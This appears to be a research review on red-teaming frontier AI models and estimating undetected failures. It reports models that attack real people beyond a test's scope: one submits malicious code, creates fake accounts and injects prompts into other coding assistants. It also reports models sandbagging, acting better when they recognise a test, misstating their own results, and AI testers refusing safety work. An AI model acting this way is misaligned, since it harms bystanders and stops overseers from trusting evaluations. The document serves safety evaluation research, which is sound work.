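At q = 1 the model has the full fault and all the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. A developer can look for a value in between at which the fault still occurs reliably and the model otherwise behaves normally. This may remove some artificial clues and obstacles, but it can't show that the fault resembles a natural one.

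Natural sandbagging might be easier to detect than the planted kind. In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, Taylor and colleagues point out that a truly deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, and testers might see that reasoning. The planted sandbaggers had been trained to underperform. But a model with its own reasons for sandbagging, they add, might resist attempts to restore its performance.

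There is also some direct evidence that the tools work on natural behaviour. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found tendencies in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including one that the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Nobody knows how many tendencies it missed, so we can't calculate what share it catches.

Another difficulty is that people invent the planted faults, so testers who think in similar ways may find them and still miss a fault that nobody would have expected. Keeping the planters and testers apart helps only a little, since both groups may have read the same papers. Developers could also use natural faults that surfaced after release, by giving the old model to testers who haven't heard about the problem. However, this only covers faults that someone eventually noticed, which are probably the easier ones to find.

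The models with planted faults have rarely been stronger than their testers, which is the objection most relevant to a very capable model. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind *AuditBench* and both sandbaggers in the main sandbagging game, was well behind the best models by 2026. Developers can respond by planting faults in their strongest models and testing them with a series of weaker testers, to measure how quickly the elicitation rate falls as the capability gap grows. Treutlein and colleagues partly addressed the objection by using a version of Sonnet 4.5. But a strong model with a simple planted fault may not use its full abilities to hide it, and a model that behaves differently under test could be much harder to catch. A high elicitation rate in such an experiment would therefore be weaker evidence about a capable model that was trying to avoid detection than about one that had picked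 up a bad habit.

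## When the tested model notices the test or the AI tester holds back

Even a competent search for weaknesses can produce as many failed attacks on an unsafe model as on a safe one. The target may recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. The AI tester may refuse some of the work, hold back effort or go easy on a model like itself.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by showing a model the record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records. Its main score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the tested models from Anthropic,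 OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

A question worded in a way that works well for one model can do little better than chance for another, so Li and colleagues picked the best few of 20 questions for each model. An assessor who asked only one question could wrongly conclude that a model can't recognise tests.

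These scores measure what a model can do when asked. They don't show whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on awareness, but that assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers didn't test.

A model's written replies are also a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell tests from real conversations using the activations of each of six open-weight models. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which replies would show it. Testers who only search transcripts for remarks about being tested will probably undercount how often models notice.

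### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they notice a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Testers with access to a model's internals can therefore sometimes undo the effect, at least when someone has trained it into the model. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

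A more recent model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested it in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of a wider set of such traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. These results are tentative, as peralice notes, and the 34% and 7% come from a single environment. If the pattern holds, good behaviour in obvious traps is weak evidence of good behaviour in ordinary work.

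Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. In its audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. The judge found this effect in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

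A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse if it decides that its surroundings are fake and nobody would get hurt. Recognising an ability test can also raise the model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

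Sandbagging would lower the score instead, and a low score can be mistaken for a clean result. AISI's auditing game showed that a skilled team can miss sandbagging, but it did not measure how often models sandbag of their own accord. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes.

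### What Mythos 5 did in July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well models could hack into simulated networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports a total of 19 actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

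In the worst run, Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to hijack other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

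Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it might have honestly mistaken them for fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They started from a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real. A simulator with no internet access then supplied the results of whatever the model did next.

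With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly after only about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning" to finish its task. An honest mistake doesn't explain its behavior well, and neither do its arguments for believing that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it often cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, although plenty of human programmers keep one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on.

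The replays also show that a model's correct answer about what it should do is weak evidence of what it will do many hours into a difficult task. Several other models attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what they said and what they did depended on the question, but it was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

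### Fewer attacks but more suspicion

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 new simulated scenarios. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge. The researchers counted how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't | Stated that its tools' results were fake |
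|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
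| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, and identified the purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment, since the newer models may just be better at recognizing tests.

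A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises the test, which happens in a share *a* of runs. Then

attack rate when it doesn't recognise the test = measured attack rate / (1 − a)

If Mythos 5.1 recognised half of its tests, its measured rate of 0.3% would imply a rate of 0.6% in the rest. If it recognised 90%, the implied rate would be 3%. For the implied rate to match Mythos 5's 60%, it would have to recognise 99.5%. Awareness alone therefore explains the whole drop only if the model recognised nearly every test, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the 0.3% is a single run out of 300, and models could recognise tests far more often than they mention it.

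The zero for Opus 5.5 is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, no attacks in 300 independent runs suggests a true rate below about 1%. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, only the other 30 runs would be informative, and the upper limit would rise to about 10%.

Another reason for caution is that Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 rarely or never delivered an attack in the new scenarios but often continued one already under way in the replayed incident. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because preparation also counted in the replays. Still, a model may readily continue an attack even if it seldom starts one.

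GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero has a simpler weakness. The model mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, but GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model usually said its tools' results were fake. It might have behaved better if it had believed the situation was real.

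Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 made that claim about a real person, and OpenAI has found signs of such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises the test, because it may have behaved well only for the test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

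Developers could better distinguish between the two explanations by running the same scenarios while suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested, as Hua and colleagues did with their trained model. If attacks returned, awareness of the test had been reducing them. If they didn't, that would support the claim of better alignment, provided the method had removed the model's recognition of the test. Outside testers usually can't do this because it requires access to the model's activations.

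### Whether an AI tester can be trusted to try

An assessor who relies on AI testers also has to trust them to make a full effort. The most direct evidence comes from AISI's tests of whether models sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that a later AISI study of four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview, also found no unprompted sabotage.

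These findings are reassuring, but like other clean results, they could have come from a model that recognised the test. They also concern research work in general, and don't show how hard a model tries when its job is to break another model, or whether it would try less hard against a close relative. Evidence on both questions is lacking, so an assessor shouldn't treat the absence of confirmed sabotage as a measurement of effort.

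Refusal is better documented. In the study by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused some of the safety work. Testers who look for refusals can detect them easily because the model openly declines. But if a program recorded every refused task as a failed attack, the tester's refusals would make the target look safer.

Favouritism by AI judges towards similar models is harder to detect. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models that resembled them when grading exam answers. When Li and colleagues had models judge how test-like real conversations were, average scores differed very little between a judge's own family (0.498) and others (0.521). That judgement has little to do with whether a model behaved well, so the result doesn't show whether AI judges would favour similar models in red teaming.

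AISI's own investigation used Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, including those for Opus 5 itself. It seems unlikely that Opus 5 simply favored Claude models, since Mythos 5 had the worst results. A smaller bias could still have affected the lower rates, and an easy way to check would be to have another developer's model reclassify a sample.

Even an impartial tester can believe a misleading explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. peralice nearly made a similar mistake while skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The marks looked like grader errors until a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misstated the numbers in its own code. Reviewers should therefore check a model's account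 of its actions against what it did.

### Checks that a weaker assessor can use

Using testers from different developers can expose a tester that goes easy on models from its own developer. If a Claude model finds nothing wrong with another Claude model and a GPT model finds a serious failure, the Claude tester missed something, though this doesn't show whether the reason was bias, low effort or bad luck. Agreement between testers is less informative, because models from different developers miss some of the same failures. Using different testers also doesn't help when the target recognises the test, since it may behave well for all of them.

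Outside investigators can add a more independent view. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate four earlier incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that METR will have access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Such an investigation can examine failures that left a record, but it can't reveal failures that no test provoked.

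An assessor can also reward testers only for failures that someone else can reproduce. This guards well against invented or exaggerated successes, but it can't reveal a failure that a tester found and didn't report. Having several testers compete makes withholding less effective, since another tester may report the same failure. However, a promised reward may not make an AI tester try harder unless training has made it respond to such rewards.

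Assessors can plant hidden faults to measure directly which faults a tester reports, whether it misses the others through weakness or lack of effort. The tester must not be able to tell the planted cases from the real ones, because this form of evaluation awareness would let it work hard only on the cases that count towards its score. Assessors should also plant some faults in models closely related to the tester, because a good record on unrelated models wouldn't reveal favouritism towards related ones.

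Known incidents can serve the same purpose. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set with internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan's first stage. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is a useful check on how well Claude reviews Claude, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 40%. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the scan may do worse on other kinds of incidents.

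Comparing tests with real use is the most direct check on evaluation awareness. If a model often cheats for customers but never in tests, the tests are misleading, whatever the reason. Before release, developers can approximate real use by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new one write the next reply. However, Li and colleagues found that the older model's style affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. Real use can't reveal a failure whose trigger hasn't come up yet, and other failures go unnoticed unless somebody looks at the records and recognises what went wrong.

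## Estimating the failures that no tester found

Testers can use the failures they found, or nearly found, to estimate how many they missed. One way is to plant faults in the model and measure what share of them the testers catch. Suppose testers catch 7 of 10 planted faults and also find 28 real failures. If they catch real failures at the same 70% rate, the model has about 40 and they have missed 12. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes an early proposal to plant faults in computer programs for this purpose. As in auditing games, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. If the testers catch only 40% of real failures, the model has 70 and they have missed 42.

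### Overlap between two teams

With a second team, nobody has to plant anything. Biologists who want to know how many frogs live in a pond catch some, mark them, put them back, and later count the marked frogs in a second catch. They call this capture-recapture. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using it to estimate how many security flaws in a program nobody has found yet. A failure that both teams find is like a marked frog that turns up again. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ failures and have m in common, the estimated total is

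N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose people find 30 distinct failures, machines find 40, and 15 are on both lists. The machines found half of the 30 that people found. If they also found half of the failures that people missed, the 40 they found are half of the total, so the total is 80. The two lists contain 55 distinct failures, which leaves 25 that neither found. Even if the assumptions hold, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 58 to 99.

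It's easy to divide by the wrong team's count. In Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, one team finds 40 bugs and another finds 20, with 4 in common. The formula gives a total of 200, but the post gets 100 because it divides the 4 shared bugs by the second team's 20 instead of the first team's 40.

The estimate of 80 assumes that the machines were as likely to find a failure the people missed as one the people found. That is rarely true, because some failures are easy for both people and machines to find. The next table shows a model with 120 failures that would produce the same three counts.

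| Failures | Total | Found by people | Found by machines | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| Hard | 100 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| All | 120 | 30 | 40 | 15 |

Most of the overlap comes from the easy failures, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. They have missed 65 failures, not 25. Geer describes a partial remedy, which is to estimate each level of difficulty separately. Here that gives about 20 easy failures and 96 hard ones, close to the truth. But this works only if testers know which failures are hard and both teams find some of the same hard ones.

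Shared blind spots distort the estimate more, because failures that neither team can recognise don't change any of the counts. If the model had another 80 of them, the estimate would still be 80. The estimate is also too low when one team learns from the other, as when an automated attacker starts from examples that people wrote. Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors whose diagnoses fill one database are often also responsible for reporting cases to the others, so the overlap is probably too large and the estimated number of cases too small. If the teams instead divide up the work, for example by leaving prompt injections to the machines, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. Neither problem can be detected from two lists, so the review recommends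 at least three.

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on eight requirements documents that NASA software professionals had inspected, and compared the estimates with the number of known defects. The median estimates were consistently too low. With two or three inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the version they preferred for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With at least four inspectors, versions that allowed for some defects being easier to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. The true errors may be larger, because the known defects in some documents were only those that had surfaced later in development. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates how many faults remain.

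By that standard, one human team and one automated team are too few. A developer would do better with four or more teams working separately, though AI attackers built on the same model would hardly count as separate teams.

The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same failure. They will almost never write identical prompts, so if they count each prompt as a separate failure, they will have no overlap and no estimate. If they count every role-play attack as one failure, nearly all their findings will overlap, and they will seem to have found almost every failure.

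### How often new kinds turn up

A single team can make an estimate from how often it still finds something new. If it has made n attempts, and f₁ kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, take one attempt out of the record at random. If its kind of failure appears nowhere else in the record, that attempt would have been a discovery for a team that had made all the others. This is true of f₁ of the n attempts. A red team that has made 10,000 attempts and seen 12 kinds of failure only once can therefore expect to find a new kind about once every 830 further attempts, as long as they come from the same process as the earlier ones.

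*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught in a forest and each path through the code as a species. In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a program that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day it had tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths had appeared only once, so the chance had fallen to less than 1 in a million. Böhme counts any crash as a new species, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't be higher than that.

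He also estimates how many paths the fuzzer could reach in total, using a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. It adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them seen exactly twice, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After a week and 973 million inputs, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was probably too high by nearly a thousand, even though the formula is supposed to give a minimum.

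Counting paths would help most when a red team has found no failures. The plain estimate is then zero, however little the team has searched, because no kind of failure has been seen exactly once. Following Böhme, the team could sort all the target's replies, including harmless ones, into categories and estimate the chance of a reply in a new category. But somebody would have to choose the categories, whereas a computer can record code paths automatically. If a dangerous reply were put in a category with harmless ones, the chance of a new category would no longer be an upper limit on the chance of a failure.

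One attempt can also reveal several new kinds of failure. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which a single run of a program covers 23 new pieces of code, so the Good-Turing formula gives a probability of 23, even though a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once. If 5 of the red team's 12 rare failures came from the same conversation, only 8 conversations would count, and the estimate would drop from 0.12% to 0.08%. In their tests on real software, this method's median error was a fifth of the older method's.

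### Why adaptive searches break the estimate

Good-Turing estimation assumes that every attempt comes from the same unchanging process. Most automated red teams violate this assumption because they use the results of earlier attacks to choose later ones.

An attacker that learns gets better at finding failures, so a failure rate based on its early attempts goes out of date. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed this for fuzzers that build on inputs which reached new code. Their chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on, and the standard estimates of the remaining risk were systematically and substantially too low. An engineer who relied on those estimates might have to search orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk.

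In an earlier paper, Böhme judged the estimates fairly good for AFL, which also adapts, but the paper includes a run in which a related formula underestimated future coverage. Ten minutes into that run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The formula's forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

Learning also distorts the count. Suppose an attacker follows each new kind of success with 20 variations of it, and most of them work. Soon every kind of failure found so far has appeared more than once, so the estimate falls to zero even if the attacker is about to find a new kind. Lee and Böhme's correction addresses an error in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

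A red team can get around this by letting the attacker learn for as long as the team wants, then freezing it, making 10,000 fresh attempts and counting only those. The result is a fair estimate for the frozen attacker, but not for one that keeps learning after release.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model refuses at first may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Two queries that have drawn only refusals can have very different probabilities, such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a trillion. The highest probability among the queries tends to rise as testers try more of them, and the paper forecasts by how much.

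They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, they assume that

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants and a is negative. Now let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the best score to expect from n queries. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and ln(1/n) is −ln n, so

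−ln n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper prints the last line with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) A graph of Q(n) against ln n is therefore a straight line, which testers can extend to more queries than they have tried. They convert a score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of drawing out the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which give a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. A shortcut is to write the two chances as powers of ten, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds.

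| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1.7% |

A red team that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries like these would probably see no failures. But the worst of 100,000 such queries would get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. An attacker who found that query and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

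The straight line is an assumption. According to statistical theory, the largest values from many kinds of distribution tend toward one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the case for assuming a straight line depends mostly on whether the forecasts are accurate.

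### How accurate the forecasts were

To test their forecasts, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and used it to forecast the worst query in a larger one. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the small sample had 900 queries and the larger one had 90,000.

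The other forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

For most of these tests, the researchers computed the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each query and searched them for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast whether any query would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

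The method also worked fairly well for harmful tendencies. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the small sample made the harmful choice more likely than not, the forecast for the worst instructions was off by an average of 14 percentage points. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in real work.

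These estimates assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who change their queries in response to the model. One unusual query can also greatly shift a line fitted to only ten points.

### Measuring very small chances

Near misses are useful only if testers can measure them, and sampling thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much testers can miss with a few samples and how to avoid needing thousands. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer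 to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To avoid taking so many samples, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the activations involved in refusal. They sample replies from this version and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version writes a reply x with probability q(x) and the original would write it with probability p(x), each harmful reply counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

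estimated chance of harm = (1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful replies among k samples

Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the 50 add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance that a reply from the original is harmful. Testers who sampled 500 replies from the original would have about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

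The correction works only if the unsafe version tends to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has an unusual failure that weaker refusals don't make more common, a small sample will probably miss it. The method also requires the model's weights and a reliable judge. The researchers tested it only on fairly small models that answer a single message without reasoning first.

Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of answering harmfully, but for one of the rewordings the chance was 19%. A very low chance for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the chance is low for another.

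Measuring many wordings is more informative. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose chance of harm is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of queries stay below the threshold, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was a fairly easy test, since the split was random and most of the "new" queries reworded requests that also appeared in the first group.

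### Failures outside the sample

Capture-recapture, Good-Turing and forecasts from near misses all extrapolate from the distribution that the testers sampled, so they can't account for failures outside it. For example, the model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would get the same three estimates if it didn't have that fault, because the failure is on neither team's list, no attempt reveals it as a new kind, and no query the testers can write comes close to triggering it.

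Researchers who use these methods acknowledge the limit. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses capture-recapture to estimate how many useful prompt changes a search has yet to find, warns that the estimate covers what its own sampling hasn't drawn, "not what no sampling process could ever find". Microsoft's post makes a similar point about kinds of bug. Before anyone had thought of cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another, nobody could have counted the bugs that allow it.

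These estimates can also fail simply because the testers found nothing. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the three Gemini Flash attackers had no successes against Gemini 4 Argon, so there was no overlap between their findings to measure and there were no new kinds of failure to count, but Argon could still break a copy of itself.

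## Calculating how much a clean result should count

When testers find nothing, they can still ask how often an unsafe model would have given them the same result. The simplest version of this calculation is the rule of three, which FAR.AI used to work out its $14,000 floor. If a model fails on a share p of attempts, the chance that n independent attempts all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

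upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. If a model passes all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

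Mistaking the limit for an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a developer has an old model that fails 0.4% of the time and a new one with no failures in 520 attempts. If the developer uses the limit, 0.57%, as the new model's rate, it will keep the old model, even though the new one is probably safer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can cause this kind of mistake, and recommend starting from whatever is already known about the risk. Starting from no knowledge is ambiguous, because two standard ways to represent ignorance give expected failure rates of 0.19% and 0.10% after the same 520 clean attempts.

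### Testing for very high reliability

A limit of 0.57% offers little reassurance if the failure is catastrophic and the model answers millions of requests a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make unlikely events certain to happen eventually.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Aircraft systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten.

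AI developers can run many more copies, and they don't have to test in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. But someone also has to check whether each output is correct, which for a language model means judging every reply. Butler and Finelli noted that this check can take longer than producing the output.

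Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at the same problem from the point of view of someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, that person should think the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 clean hours there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours can't conclude that the program will probably run for a million unless they more or less believed it before testing.

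A good track record could justify such a belief, but not a very strong one. If a developer's last n systems all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes give 92%. The formula assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model that is more capable than any before it. Testers also can't simply add the clean hours before a repair to those after it, because the repair can introduce a new fault.

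### Comparing an unsafe model with an acceptable one

An upper limit doesn't tell an assessor how far to change their mind. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial brings out a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. These are the elicitation rates, and q₀ can be above zero because even an acceptable model may fail occasionally. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − q₁)ⁿ for the unsafe model and (1 − q₀)ⁿ for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

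Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ. If Λ is 1, the result provides no evidence about whether the model is safe, and if Λ is 0.1, the result cuts the odds to a tenth of their previous value.

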